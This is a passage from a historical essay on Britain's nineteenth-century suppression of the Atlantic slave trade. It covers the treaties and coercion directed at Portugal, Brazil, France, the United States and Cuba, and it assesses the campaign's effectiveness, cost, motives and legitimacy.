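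Emily Haslam raises a more damaging objection, which Lobban sets out in a review of her book. The courts that decided whether a capture was lawful treated the people aboard as property, whose fate depended on that decision. Captives could not bring a claim or even ask to be put ashore. Under a British Act of 1824, slaves whom the navy seized were "forfeited to the sole use of His Majesty", and only then could the Crown free them. Lobban doubts some of Haslam's wider argument, especially her idea that international law itself owes a debt for its failures. He thinks it makes more sense to blame the people who argued against Africans' rights, since the law was in dispute at the time.

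Martinez has a strong case that these were the first standing international courts with a humanitarian purpose, although British officials often sat on them alone. The case for calling them human rights courts is much weaker. The Freetown judges plainly thought that the people on the Maria da Gloria deserved their freedom, but the treaty made the result depend on the ship's nationality and the place of capture, so the judges gave the captives back.

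## Dealing with states that refused or did not comply

The slave ship Maria da Gloria went back to its owner because Portugal had never let Britain interfere with its trade south of the equator. A joint court could enforce only what a government had agreed to. In the 1830s, Portugal would not extend its search treaty, and Brazil had accepted full search but did little to stop captives landing on its own beaches. France allowed searches on narrow terms, and the United States allowed none. Britain eventually seized Portuguese and Brazilian ships without consent. It sometimes went beyond what France and the United States had allowed too, but backed down when the quarrels became dangerous.

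### Portugal, 1834 to 1842

Lord Palmerston negotiated with Portugal from 1834 to 1839. McGregor (2019), in *Lord Palmerston and British Anti-Slavery, 1830-1865*, counts three rounds of talks with four Portuguese governments. In April 1836 the two sides had a treaty ready to sign, but the Portuguese minister left office the next day and his successor wanted to renegotiate. That December Portugal banned the trade by decree. Palmerston complained that no Portuguese authority had ever taken effective steps to punish it, and many slavers who had lost the protection of the Spanish flag were switching to the Portuguese one. He finally sent an ultimatum, which Lisbon ignored for nine months.

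In August 1839 Palmerston ordered the navy to seize any slave ship flying the Portuguese flag on the high seas, north or south of the equator, whether it carried captives or was only equipped to carry them. Officers were to take the ship to a British port for trial in a British court, with no Portuguese judge. The captives would be freed in the colony where the court sat. Britain would send the crew to Lisbon in the hope that Portugal would punish them.

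Palmerston also wanted an Act of Parliament, so that British courts could try the ships and nobody could sue the officers who had seized them. The Duke of Wellington blocked the first bill in the House of Lords, partly because he thought it unconstitutional for ministers to ask for Parliament's backing before going to war. Palmerston therefore issued the orders an hour before the prime minister moved the bill again, and this time it passed.

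Palmerston's legal case for the seizures was that Portugal had broken its treaties so persistently that Britain had acquired a right to act. Portugal answered that the British Parliament could not supply consent that the Portuguese sovereign had withheld. Portugal was right about consent, since Sir William Scott had ruled in *Le Louis* that only a treaty could grant a right to search foreign ships in peacetime. Palmerston's better argument was that Portugal had already promised Britain much of what it was now refusing to do, and that an injured state could use limited force against one that broke its word. On this argument the seizures were hostile acts rather than policing, as Palmerston admitted in private when he wrote that Britain was "morally at war" with Portugal.

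Portugal stationed a frigate off Belém, at the mouth of the Tagus, and appealed to the other powers that had signed at Vienna. Only Belgium and France responded, both offering to mediate, and Palmerston declined. He sent three more ships of the line to the Tagus in case Portugal retaliated, and planned to take its African colonies if it declared war. But he refused to blockade the Portuguese coast or send a squadron to Lisbon to force Portugal to sign. McGregor thinks this shows that Palmerston was more careful than his reputation for gunboat diplomacy suggests. He was, but he could be careful because the navy could already seize any Portuguese slaver at sea.

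In July 1842, with Palmerston out of office, Portugal signed a treaty that let British warships search its vessels on both sides of the equator and let courts condemn those fitted out for slaving. The treaty also put Portuguese judges back on the courts that tried Portuguese ships. This was a gain for Lisbon because, although Portugal could refuse a treaty before 1839 and keep its southern trade, after that it would lose ships even if it refused, in courts where it had no judges.

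### Brazil's treaty and its unenforced law

Britain made ending the slave trade a condition of its help in winning recognition for newly independent Brazil. Under the treaty of 23 November 1826, Brazilians had to stop trading in slaves three years after ratification. Article I provided that any Brazilian slave trading after that would be "deemed and treated as piracy". Other articles carried over the search rules and mixed commissions from Britain's treaties with Portugal. The ban began on 13 March 1830, with six months' grace for ships already at sea.

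Brazil passed a law of its own on 7 November 1831. It freed every captive brought in from abroad and threatened importers with fines, the cost of returning the captives to Africa, and three to nine years in prison. Brazilians came to call it a law "for the English to see". Brito considers this too dismissive, because the trade fell considerably in the law's first three years and abolitionists cited the law in their arguments long afterwards. But the law was weak against planters who wanted labour. Some Brazilian naval officers refused to command patrols because it would damage their social standing, and many Africans with a claim to freedom had to stay in their masters' custody while they waited for a ruling. By 1835 the trade was growing again.

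Britain still had the right to search Brazilian ships, but only until a date that Palmerston had worked out. In 1830 and 1831 the Brazilian chargé d'affaires in London, de Mattos, argued that the mixed commissions had become pointless now that all Brazilian slaving was illegal. Palmerston replied that a separate article in the Portuguese convention of 1817, which Brazil had taken over, preserved the search rules and the courts for fifteen years after complete abolition, until 13 March 1845. Brazil kept his letter, and on 12 March 1845 its government informed Britain that the right of search would end the next day.

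Lopes Gama, a member of Brazil's Council of State, thought this was a mistake without a new agreement. The piracy article had no expiry date, and Britain could now use it without the rules that had limited it. The council preferred to wait for a British offer, hoping for terms like those France had obtained, under which captured ships were tried in their home country.

### The Aberdeen Act

Lord Aberdeen, who had replaced Palmerston as foreign secretary, asked the government's law officers what rights Britain had left. They advised in May 1845 that the search rules had lapsed but Article I had not. In August, Parliament passed an Act on that basis, which let British warships seize Brazilian slave ships on the high seas and British courts condemn them.

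Aberdeen reasoned that Brazil had agreed by treaty to have its slavers treated as pirates, whom any navy could seize. Nothing in Article I gave Brazil the sole right to punish them. He told Brazil's minister in London that if Brazil had wanted that right, it should have insisted on different wording in 1826.

The minister, Lisboa, replied that only the Brazilian crown could punish Brazilian subjects. Most lawyers would have agreed with him, including Henry Wheaton, the American author of a standard textbook, because a state's own definition of piracy did not bind foreigners outside its jurisdiction. The British government had taken much the same view in January 1835, when its law officers advised that Article I left the trial of slavers to the municipal court in Rio, under Brazilian law. Ten years later, Aberdeen needed a reading of the article that the law officers had rejected.

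In 1845 a British ship captured the Brazilian schooner Felicidade, which was fitted out for slaving but had no captives aboard. Her crew retook her and killed the British sailors in charge. A British court sentenced the men to death, but the Court of Criminal Appeal overturned the convictions because the capture had been illegal and slave trading was not piracy under the law of nations. The judges were not ruling on Aberdeen's Act, and the jurist Robert Phillimore later cited the case as proof that Britain had needed it. But the case meant that the Act could rest only on the treaty's wording, not on the general law of piracy.

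### The navy in Brazilian harbours

At first the Act did not visibly reduce the trade. The British Foreign Office estimated the number of captives landed in Brazil each year as follows.

| Year | Captives landed, roughly |
|---|---|
| 1845 | 19,000 |
| 1846 | 50,000 |
| 1847 | 56,000 |
| 1848 | 60,000 |
| 1849 | 54,000 |
| 1850 | 23,000 |
| 1851 | 3,300 |
| 1852 | under 1,000 |

Officials were estimating the size of a secret trade, so the figures for single years are uncertain, but the rise after 1845 and the collapse after 1849 are far too large to be counting errors. Parliament had also encouraged the trade it was trying to stop when, in 1846, it began to remove the extra duty on foreign slave-grown sugar, which made Brazilian plantations more profitable.

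Palmerston returned to the Foreign Office that year. The Act did not mention Brazil's territorial waters, and he took this to mean that the navy could act there. Some captains had already taken slavers inside Brazilian harbours, and Admiral Reynolds, who commanded the station, had reprimanded his officers for giving Brazil just cause for offence. In April 1850 Palmerston overruled him and told the Admiralty that the navy could make captures anywhere in Brazilian waters. If a captured ship was unfit to reach a British court, the officers could destroy her on the spot.

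The most serious clash came at the start of July 1850 in the river at Paranaguá, south of Rio. As HMS Cormorant towed out three slave ships, slave traders who had taken over the harbour fort fired on her, killing one British sailor and wounding two. Her commander, Schomberg, then burned two of the slave ships within sight of the fort, saying they could not survive the voyage to St Helena. In Rio, crowds stoned British sailors and attacked boarding houses for three days, and rumours spread that the British would shell the city and carry off the crown jewels.

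The British minister in Rio, James Hudson, had wanted to go much further. In 1848 he proposed occupying Brazilian islands, blockading Rio and Bahia until they ran short of food, and provoking a slave revolt in Bahia. Palmerston adopted none of these proposals. His orders of April 1850 told captains to act only where nobody was likely to resist successfully. In November, four months after Paranaguá, he added that they should avoid provoking the authorities unnecessarily and should speak to them before making a capture in a Brazilian port. Even with these limits, Kaufmann and Pape count the episode as a short war.

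In September 1850 Brazil passed a new law against the trade, named for the justice minister, Eusébio de Queirós, and this time enforced it. The law sent importers before naval judges instead of local juries, which had been reluctant to convict their neighbours. Britain withdrew its warships from Brazilian waters in 1852, on condition that the trade did not resume, and repealed the Aberdeen Act in 1869.

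### Who ended the Brazilian trade

On 3 September 1850, the day before Brazil's law against the slave trade, Palmerston boasted to the First Lord of the Admiralty that the navy's operations had achieved in weeks what years of diplomatic notes had not. In 1970 the historian Leslie Bethell also credited British pressure. Later historians have argued that Brazilian slaveholders feared their own slaves, whose numbers the trade kept increasing, and yellow fever, which broke out in 1849–50 and which many Brazilians blamed on slave ships.

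In *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850*, Needell (2002) re-examines the evidence on slavery, the African trade and the epidemic, and doubts these newer explanations. Fear of revolt fits the timing poorly. Muslim slaves and freedmen rose in Salvador, the capital of Bahia, in 1835 and frightened slaveholders across the country, yet the trade expanded in the following years. Yellow fever fits the date better, but it would have been an odd reason to take on the richest merchants in Rio if nothing else was pressing the government to do so.

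The essay *British Empire and the Suppression of the Slave Trade to Brazil* takes a third approach, placing the end of the trade within the world economy. On this view, each new commodity market that merchants tied into world trade created different problems for slaveholders and for their opponents. This helps explain why the trade surged in the late 1840s, when foreign demand for Brazil's crops was growing. It explains less well why Brazil moved to end the trade in 1850, when that demand remained.

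British force probably decided when the trade ended. Five years of captures on the high seas had failed to stop it, whereas the Brazilian government acted within about ten weeks of the British first burning ships at Paranaguá. However, the navy could never have guarded several thousand miles of Brazilian coast, and landings stayed low after it left. Keeping them low required Brazilian police and judges who were willing to act against importers, and a cabinet strong enough to back them. Brazil had a law against the trade in 1831 but no such cabinet. A Brazilian minister who wanted to end the trade could now also tell the planters that the alternative was British warships in their harbours, a much better argument than any the 1826 treaty had given him.

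### France accepts a search right and takes it back

France had refused Britain a right of search at one congress after another. In April 1831 Palmerston told the French government that the navy had boarded a French slaver, La Caroline, ignored her captain's appeal to his flag, and delivered the ship and her 51 captives to the French colony of Gorée. The navy had recently done the same with several other ships, including five that together carried more than 2,000 people. Palmerston justified seizing La Caroline by saying that four of the captives were British subjects whom the court at Sierra Leone had already freed once, but he gave no justification for the other seizures. Talleyrand, now the French ambassador in London, protested that Britain had violated French sovereignty, and Palmerston ignored his letter.

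Britain was seizing French ships, though a decade earlier Castlereagh had apologised for less. But Louis-Philippe's government, which had come to power in the revolution of July 1830, badly needed a friend in Europe. According to the memoirs of the Duc de Broglie, French ministers thought they could either contest the seizures or sign a treaty to regulate them, and it was a bad time to contest them. At the end of 1831 they signed a treaty allowing limited searches, and in 1833 they extended it to cover ships equipped for slaving. France at least kept the right to try captured French ships in its own courts.

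Russia faced milder pressure in 1839. A British officer seized the Goloubtchik, which was flying Russian colours, and brought her to England as a suspected Spanish slaver in disguise. When Russia insisted that she was Russian, Palmerston returned her at once, although the First Lord of the Admiralty told him that her captain meant to sail straight to Africa for slaves. A few weeks later Russia's foreign minister, Nesselrode, told his ambassador to negotiate the general treaty that Palmerston wanted.

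On 20 December 1841 Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia signed that treaty in London. It gave each of them the right to search the others' merchant ships in the Atlantic and Indian Oceans, and came closer than anything before it to the league Castlereagh had proposed. All of them except France ratified it.

French opinion had turned against Britain the year before, when the two governments backed opposite sides in a crisis over Egypt's influence in Syria. The French public had paid little attention to the boarding of French merchant ships while the two countries were friendly, but now resented it. The American minister in Paris, Lewis Cass, encouraged this resentment by warning the French foreign minister, François Guizot, that the treaty would limit national sovereignty. In 1845 Britain had to suspend the searches it had been making since 1831 and accept joint patrols instead.

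Kaufmann and Pape call this the campaign's most serious harm to British security. They argue that poor relations with France pushed Britain towards Russia, which encouraged Tsar Nicholas I to misjudge Britain before the Crimean War. That argument depends on many causal steps, and the quarrel over Syria would have damaged relations with France without any slave-trade treaty. The direct result was that Britain lost a right to search one of the larger merchant fleets in the Atlantic.

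### The United States holds out until 1862

In 1820 Stratford Canning, the British minister in Washington, asked the United States to accept searches and mixed courts. *Chained to History*, a study of slavery in American foreign relations, uses the diary and letters of John Quincy Adams, then secretary of state, to set out his two main objections.

Adams objected to the courts because an American accused of a crime had a constitutional right to a grand jury and a trial jury, and a mixed commission could provide neither. He objected to searches because of impressment, the seizure of sailors from American ships that had helped to cause the War of 1812. Britain had never renounced impressment, and Adams feared that officers who boarded American ships for slaves in peacetime would board them for sailors in the next war. When Canning asked whether he could imagine anything worse than the slave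 trade, he answered that a peacetime right of search would be "making slaves of ourselves".

The impressment argument was stronger than it now sounds, because Britain could have removed it by giving up impressment but would not. Still, Adams offered little as an alternative beyond having ships of the two navies cruise together and share information.

The piracy convention that Britain and the United States signed in March 1824, which the House had pressed for, included a right of search. The Senate removed the provisions allowing searches off the American coast and the capture of either country's citizens aboard a third country's ship. Britain refused the altered text, and the convention never took effect. John Quincy Adams blamed much of the opposition on the presidential election, in which he was a candidate. He also noted that some southern senators had panicked at speeches in the British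 Parliament about abolishing slavery itself.

From 1839 Palmerston tried to act without American consent. He accepted that Britain had no right to search a genuine American ship. But any slaver could hoist an American flag, so he claimed a "right of visit", which allowed an officer to board a ship and check her papers to see whether she was American. The distinction was reasonable in principle, but a merchant captain whose ship was boarded by armed British sailors was unlikely to appreciate it.

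In October 1840 Commander Matson stopped the Tigris near Luanda. Although she turned out to be American, he sent her to Salem, Massachusetts, for trial. Palmerston told the Admiralty to leave genuine American ships alone even when they were slaving, and quickly told Washington that he had disowned the capture. The American secretary of state, John Forsyth, still warned that further intrusions would lead to war. Palmerston continued to claim the right of visit. In 1842 the two countries agreed to joint cruising, so American slavers had little to fear unless an American warship was near.

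Twenty years later Abraham Lincoln's government accepted the search treaty that Adams had turned down. *Chained to History* attributes the change to Lincoln's need to keep European powers from supporting the Confederacy, which mattered more in 1862 than the rights of neutral ships. Secession had also removed the southern senators. The treaty set up mixed courts, including one in New York, despite the constitutional objection that Adams had thought unanswerable.

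### Cuba

The American treaty mattered most for Cuba, the last large market. Spain had accepted searches in 1817 and the equipment clause in 1835, so Britain already had nearly all the legal powers it could ask for at sea. But slavers could sail for Africa under the American flag, and Spain did little to stop landings on the island. Kaufmann and Pape date the effective Cuban ban to 1867 and attribute it to British coercion.

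Britain put pressure on Spain, and the two countries had a war scare in 1853, but Britain never treated Havana as it had treated Paranaguá. It was quarrelling with the United States over Cuba in the 1850s, and a British attack on the island might well have ended with the Americans taking it as another slave state. The Cuban trade outlived the Brazilian one by about fifteen years and ended only after slavers lost the protection of the American flag in 1862 and the United States abolished slavery in 1865. Coercion probably did less to end the trade in Cuba than in Brazil.

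### Why Britain treated them differently

McGregor argues that Palmerston ranked nations on a scale of civilisation and thought more force was permissible against those lower down. On this scale, France, Russia and the United States were "advanced", Portugal and Brazil merely "civilised", and African rulers "barbarous". Palmerston did use such language in September 1850, when he told the governor of Hong Kong that half-civilised governments "require a dressing down every eight or ten years to keep them in order". But in 1851 he wrote that "limited power and not limited right" had generally made Britain rely on persuasion and treaties.

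These explanations are hard to separate, because the states Palmerston looked down on were mostly the ones that could not retaliate. France is the best test, because he ranked it equally high in 1831 and 1845. It gave in to Britain in 1831, when it needed British friendship, but got what it wanted in 1845, when it no longer relied on that friendship. This suggests that power and need mattered rather than rank, though contempt must have made it easier for Britain to burn ships in a Brazilian river.

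Naval strength alone does not explain why Britain treated Portugal and the United States differently. The American navy in 1840 was no match for the British one, but a war with the United States would have endangered Canada and cut off a major trading partner, so Britain stood to lose much even if it won. Portugal could threaten little beyond the property of British merchants in Lisbon.

Dependence on Britain brought states to agree faster than force did, but its effect faded sooner. Adams suggested in 1820 that the Dutch and Portuguese had agreed to searches out of "dependence upon or of obligation to" Britain, and Brazil signed in 1826 because it wanted recognition. After twenty years of Brazilian independence, Britain could no longer offer recognition in exchange, and Brazil let the search right lapse at the first opportunity. Lincoln's need for Britain was just as temporary, but by the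 time the Union won its war it had abolished slavery and no longer had a reason to end the treaty.

Domestic opinion mattered mainly in states that could act on it without serious consequences. When the French public was angry in 1841, Guizot could leave a treaty unratified and face nothing worse than British annoyance. The crowds in Rio in July 1850 were at least as angry, but British warships were in Brazil's harbours, and the cabinet had to choose between suppressing the trade itself and letting the British navy do it.

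## Judging whether the campaign worked and what it cost

Britain had been working against other countries' slavers for more than fifty years when Cuba banned further imports in 1867. Whether the campaign worked depends on what one counts. Treaty signatures are the easiest to count, since every treaty has a date. One can also count the ships the navy caught or the captives who crossed the Atlantic. The most important number is how many more captives would have crossed if Britain had left the trade alone, and historians can only guess at it.

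### Signatures and captures

By 1830 the campaign had largely succeeded in getting governments to promise to end the trade. Portugal and Spain had joined the condemnation at Vienna, Brazil had agreed to a ban, and France, the Netherlands and the United States had laws of their own. Yet Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish ships carried 96 percent of the captives who left Africa between 1826 and 1850, according to the estimates in SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, an online database of slaving voyages.

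A promise to end the trade could even increase it for a while. Brazil's treaty with Britain set a deadline of March 1830, so merchants rushed to fit out ships before then. According to SlaveVoyages, the trade to Brazil peaked in 1828 and 1829.

The capture figures look more impressive. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a blog post summarising research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan that uses new archival data on the naval patrols, gives some 1,600 captured ships and 150,000 people freed. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, credits the West African squadron alone with capturing 486 ships and freeing 145,000 captives between 1831 and 1865. The ship counts may differ because the larger one includes other stations, earlier years and empty ships. The counts of people are harder to reconcile, since they leave only 5,000 people freed before 1831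 or away from West Africa.

The share is small on either count. About two million captives left Africa between 1826 and 1866, so even if the navy had freed all 150,000 in those years, that would have been about one in thirteen. The number of captures depended partly on how many cruisers Britain sent. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the West African patrol averaged fewer than ten ships before 1835, about fifteen from then until 1843, and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. Capture counts also leave out any voyages that the patrol deterred.

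### How many people crossed

These are the SlaveVoyages estimates of captives leaving Africa, in thousands, by the ship's nationality. They include people who died at sea and people the navy later freed.

| Years | Portugal and Brazil | Spain and Uruguay | Britain | France | Others | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1776–1800 | 673 | 6 | 749 | 433 | 147 | 2,009 | 80 |
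| 1801–1825 | 1,161 | 168 | 284 | 136 | 129 | 1,877 | 75 |
| 1826–1850 | 1,300 | 401 | 0 | 68 | 2 | 1,771 | 71 |
| 1851–1866 | 9 | 216 | 0 | 0 | under 1 | 226 | 14 |

The total fell by only 6 percent between the first quarter of the century and the second, and Britain's own withdrawal more than accounts for that. Without the British ships, the trade grew by 11 percent. Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish ships carried 372,000 more captives than before, which more than covered the 284,000 that British ships no longer carried. (The table understates the importance of the American flag, which many captains flew only on the way out.)

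The Vienna declaration falls in the middle of the 1801–1825 row, so these totals cannot show a dip in the years just after it. If there was one, it did not last. Kaufmann and Pape put exports from West Africa in the late 1840s at more than 78,000 a year, close to the peak of the 1780s, even though the patrol was by then three times its old size. Exports fell steeply only after Brazil began enforcing its own ban in 1850.

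All these numbers are estimates. SlaveVoyages has some record of about four in five of the ships that landed captives, or two-thirds if a higher rival estimate of the whole trade is right. Manning and Liu used Bayesian statistics to fill gaps in the known routes and numbers, and made separate estimates for each decade from the 1650s to the 1860s. Illegal traders had good reason to leave no records, so the later totals are more likely to be too low than too high. If they are too low, the campaign was less successful than it appears.

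The SlaveVoyages database also suggests that Kaufmann and Pape's average of 525,000 captives a decade for 1811 to 1850 is too low. It gives about 708,000 a decade for 1826 to 1850, and the figure for the preceding fifteen years could not plausibly be low enough to bring the average down to theirs. They may have counted arrivals instead of departures, but deaths at sea would explain only part of the gap. Marryat's figure of 80,000 a year looked inflated beside their average, but seems much less so beside the database's figures.

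### What would have happened otherwise

Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 percent of the slave trade, and independent French and American decisions with the rest. They cite two historians for the figure but show no calculation. They seem to have divided the trade by market and credited each country's share to whoever ended it. A rough check by the ships' nationality gives a similar split, since French and American ships carried 19 percent of the captives who left Africa between 1776 and 1825, and all other ships carried 81 percent.

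If that is how the figure arose, it divides the credit for ending the trade and does not measure how many people the campaign spared. It is also a generous estimate of Britain's share, since Brazil's own police and judges kept the Brazilian trade closed, and events in the United States did much to end the Cuban one. According to Marginal Revolution's summary, Gwee and Tan find that the patrols reduced the trade modestly at best and that Brazil's law of 1850 had the large effect. They give Britain some credit for that law because British seizures under the Aberdeen Act put pressure on Brazil.

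If the trade had continued after 1850 at its average rate for the previous twenty-five years, about 1.13 million captives would have left Africa by the end of 1866. SlaveVoyages estimates that 226,000 did, so by this rough measure about 900,000 people escaped the crossing. How many of them escaped because of Britain depends on when Brazil would have banned the trade on its own. If British pressure brought the ban forward by only five years, that number falls below 300,000.

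History Reclaimed, a group that defends Britain's historical record against its critics, goes much further and claims that slavery would have continued indefinitely without Britain's change of heart. That is hard to believe, because France freed its colonial slaves in the revolution of 1848 and the United States freed its own after a civil war, and British pressure caused neither. More plausibly, the trade to Brazil and Cuba would have lasted another decade or two, which would still have carried hundreds of thousands more people into slavery.

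### Lives and money

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 British people died in the campaign, mostly from disease. Their count includes the navy, the army garrisons in West Africa, officials at the Freetown court and the expeditions inland. One of these, a government-backed expedition up the Niger in 1841–42, was meant to open the region to trade other than slaves, but it failed with heavy loss of life. History Reclaimed gives a little over 2,000 casualties on the warships, nearly all of them deaths. The two figures may be compatible, since they cover different groups. However, *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* misreports the 5,000 as deaths of seamen alone.

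Their estimate of the economic cost is better known but much less reliable. They put the cost at roughly 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, made up as follows.

| Source of loss | Percent of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Suppression itself: diplomacy, courts and the navy | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners at emancipation | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
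| Giving up the slave trade and the sale of goods to slavers | 0.55 |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business in shipping sugar | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for consumers in Britain | 0.24 |
| Total as printed | 1.78 |

The rows add up to 1.95, which is 0.17 more than the printed total. The total seems to leave out the row for lost exports to West Africa, which is 0.17. Kaufmann and Pape may have done this on purpose, because those exports included goods that traders exchanged for captives, and the slave-trade row already covers supplies of that kind. But they give no reason, and it may be a mistake. They give the table's source as "Kaufmann and Pape 1999", which is missing from their list of references, so a reader cannot trace how they calculated any of the rows.

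At least one row of the table checks out. Kaufmann and Pape say that Britain's national debt of £800 million was about 225 percent of its yearly income, so that income was about £356 million. The £20 million that Parliament paid to slave owners was therefore 5.6 percent of one year's income, or 0.09 percent a year over sixty years.

It is less clear that the payment to slave owners belongs in the table. It went toward ending slavery in British colonies and did nothing directly about foreign slave ships. Many of the owners lived in England, so much of the money passed from taxpayers to other people in Britain without making the country poorer. The export rows may also overstate the loss. Kaufmann and Pape do not say whether they count the whole value of the lost sales or only the lost profit, and the whole value would be too high because some of the workers and money would have been used elsewhere.

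A larger problem is that most of the table measures the cost of Britain's withdrawal from the trade. A country that abolished its own trade and largely ignored everyone else's, as the United States did, would have borne most of the same losses. Pursuing foreign slavers added mainly the 0.05 percent, which is less than 3 percent of either total. That figure is an average, and the burden was heavier at times. Gwee and Tan find that more than 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery duty in the late 1840s and early 1850s.

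Kaufmann and Pape's comparison with modern foreign aid depends on the cost figure chosen. Rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of national product in untied aid (aid that the recipient may spend anywhere) from 1975 to 1996. The printed total is nearly eight times that average, while the direct cost of suppression is less than a quarter of it.

Kaufmann and Pape could fairly answer that staying out of the trade was a decision Britain had to keep making. France abolished slavery during its revolution and restored it in 1802, and Britain could have returned to the trade once it saw that foreigners had taken over its business. On that argument, the lost trade does belong in the total. But the total is then the cost of Britain's whole break with slavery, and 1.8 percent is the wrong figure for the cost of making other states comply.

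### Why Britain kept paying

Kaufmann and Pape trace Britain's willingness to pay to religion and domestic politics. The core of the abolitionist movement came from Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers. The law barred them from universities and many offices. They saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the bishops and landowners who shut them out, and many believed that God punished whole nations for their sins. In 1807 the abolitionist writer James Stephen told readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the causes of God's anger with Britain. People who thought this way considered lost exports a minor matter.

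Dissenters were never close to a majority, so Kaufmann and Pape add a second step to the explanation, which they call a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two groups trade votes. Here politicians adopted the abolitionists' programme and got only the credit for a popular cause, because the abolitionists disagreed about everything else and had no other votes to offer. In 1807 the cause had only about thirty committed supporters in the Commons. After the Reform Act of 1832 widened the vote, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of the electorate, and the gap between the two main parties at elections from 1835 to 1857 ranged from 4 to 16 percent, so neither party could safely offend Dissenters.

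If this is right, British policy should have followed British politics and continued despite poor results abroad. It mostly did. Britain stepped up both its patrols and its diplomacy from about 1835, although the trade was not shrinking. In 1841 a Whig government proposed lowering the duties on foreign sugar, most of it grown by slaves, and fell after thirty-three of its own MPs deserted it.

Parliament equalised the sugar duties anyway in 1846, which raised demand for captives in Cuba and Brazil. Protecting colonial sugar had been costing British consumers at least £5 million a year, and this time, Kaufmann and Pape say, the public mobilised against the abolitionists. Dissenter votes were enough to keep a naval squadron at sea but not to keep sugar prices high indefinitely.

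According to Kaufmann and Pape, historians now generally reject Eric Williams's 1944 argument for a commercial motive, which held that Caribbean slavery was already in decline and that ending it suited British capitalism. Britain's shares of the slave trade and of world sugar output were both rising in 1807, and the West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked at 21 percent in 1803–07.

The other argument, that Britain wanted to deny captives to its competitors after giving up the trade itself, fits 1814 well but the later campaign badly. West India merchants made that case in 1814 and went on supporting action against foreign slavers. But by 1833, six years before Britain began seizing Portuguese ships on its own authority, the planters' bloc in the Commons had shrunk to between twelve and nineteen reliable members. By then, cutting off captives to Cuba and Brazil would mainly have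 raised the price of sugar and coffee for British buyers. In 1846 Britain also opened its home market to the planters' rivals, which a government intent on protecting its planters would be unlikely to do.

Britain's naval supremacy made the campaign possible, but protecting that supremacy is not a convincing motive for it. French and American critics suspected that the searches were really about control of the sea, and Britain's refusal to support the Tsar's neutral naval force in 1818 does look like an attempt to guard its supremacy. But if control had been the aim, Britain should have valued search rights for their own sake and gained something useful from its African bases. The bases were thousands of miles from the main sea routes, and senior admirals were still complaining in 1849–50 that the African squadron took ships away from more important work. Britain kept the squadron there even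 during the Crimean War. It also gave up its right to search French ships in 1845, and in 1858 it began searching for slavers in Cuban waters but withdrew when the Americans objected.

In 1850 Parliament defeated a motion by the MP William Hutt to end the patrols, according to Sullivan's *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*. Hutt had asked the Commons in 1845 how Britons would feel if American or Russian warships burned British smuggling vessels. Gwee and Tan examined the votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade, was the main reason for supporting them.

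Their finding counts against the commercial explanation, since the patrols brought Britain no direct economic benefit. It is also in slight tension with Kaufmann and Pape, who think that politicians mostly went along with abolitionists because resisting them was riskier. The two accounts are compatible if Dissenters tended to elect MPs who shared their convictions. Party affiliation would not have distinguished conviction from fear of the political risk, because the Liberals, according to History Reclaimed, were evenly divided over the patrols. Kaufmann and Pape add that some defenders of the squadron in 1850 argued from national prestige, since Britain had been identified with the cause for so long that stopping would have looked like defeat. In a study of votes, an MP who voted for that reason might appear to have acted on principle.

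## Judging whether the imposition was legitimate

The MPs who voted to keep the patrols in 1850 may well have acted on principle, but sincerely holding a principle does not by itself give anyone the right to force it on others. Britain's claim to that right looks weakest where the campaign affected people who were not represented in any of the negotiations.

### Who was not asked

No African ruler had an envoy at Vienna, although the slave trade started in African ports. Many rulers on the coast taxed the trade or sold captives themselves. They stood to lose income, much as Cuban planters did, and nobody offered them anything like the £400,000 that Spain received.

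Some African rulers knew enough law to use it. In 1840 King Siaka, who ruled at Gallinas on the coast south of Sierra Leone, protested against a British blockade that kept his people from trading for grain. He argued in a letter that the law of nations applied "although we are Africans", and that it did not allow a navy to blockade a foreign port in peacetime. Spanish slave traders may have drafted the letter for him, but the argument was still good, and it was close to the one Sir William Scott had accepted from the owners of Le Louis.

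The captives had no government to speak for them, though some acted for themselves. In 1826 the mixed commission at Freetown ordered two Brazilian slavers, the Activo and the Perpetuo Defensor, returned to their owners because the British navy had caught them south of the equator. The Africans, still aboard in quarantine, revolted, seized boats and reached the shore. The British government's law officers then let the colony treat them as free.

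Haiti had gone further against slavery than any power at Vienna. Enslaved people there had defeated the French, declared independence in 1804 and abolished slavery in their constitution. France still claimed the country as its colony in 1815 and would very likely have refused to meet a Haitian envoy, so inviting one would probably have prevented Castlereagh from getting his declaration. But leaving Haiti out also excluded the one state with a reason to ask why the text condemned the slave trade and not slavery. Haiti joined the treaty network in 1839 by accepting the search conventions that Britain and France had made with each other, while France still held slaves in its own Caribbean islands.

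### Rank and the form of a treaty

Keene (2007), in *A Case Study of the Construction of International Hierarchy*, compares the slave-trade treaties that Britain made with European maritime powers, American republics, Muslim rulers in north and east Africa, and the rulers on the west coast whom officials called "Native Chiefs", and asks why the treaties differed. He finds that relative strength played a part, but that a legal doctrine from the late eighteenth century mattered more. The doctrine treated treaties as a main source of international law and separated a "family of civilized nations" from "barbarous peoples". McGregor builds on this comparison using the Foreign Office's drafts and letters, and most of the following details come from him.

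| Britain's partner | How the two sides made the treaty | Who searched and judged |
|---|---|---|
| France, Russia, Austria, Prussia | They negotiated the text together | Either navy could search; each state tried its own ships |
| Smaller European states | Britain invited most of them to join the French conventions, with a form letter that had blanks for the country's name | Search was mutual on paper; many had no duty to send warships; most kept their own courts |
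| South American republics | Britain sent a standard draft copied from its 1835 treaty with Spain | Search was mutual on paper; most accepted joint courts with Britain |
| The Sultan of Zanzibar | Representatives of both rulers exchanged formal powers and signed articles | British warships did the policing |
| Rulers on the West African coast | A naval officer brought a one-page agreement | British warships and British courts only |

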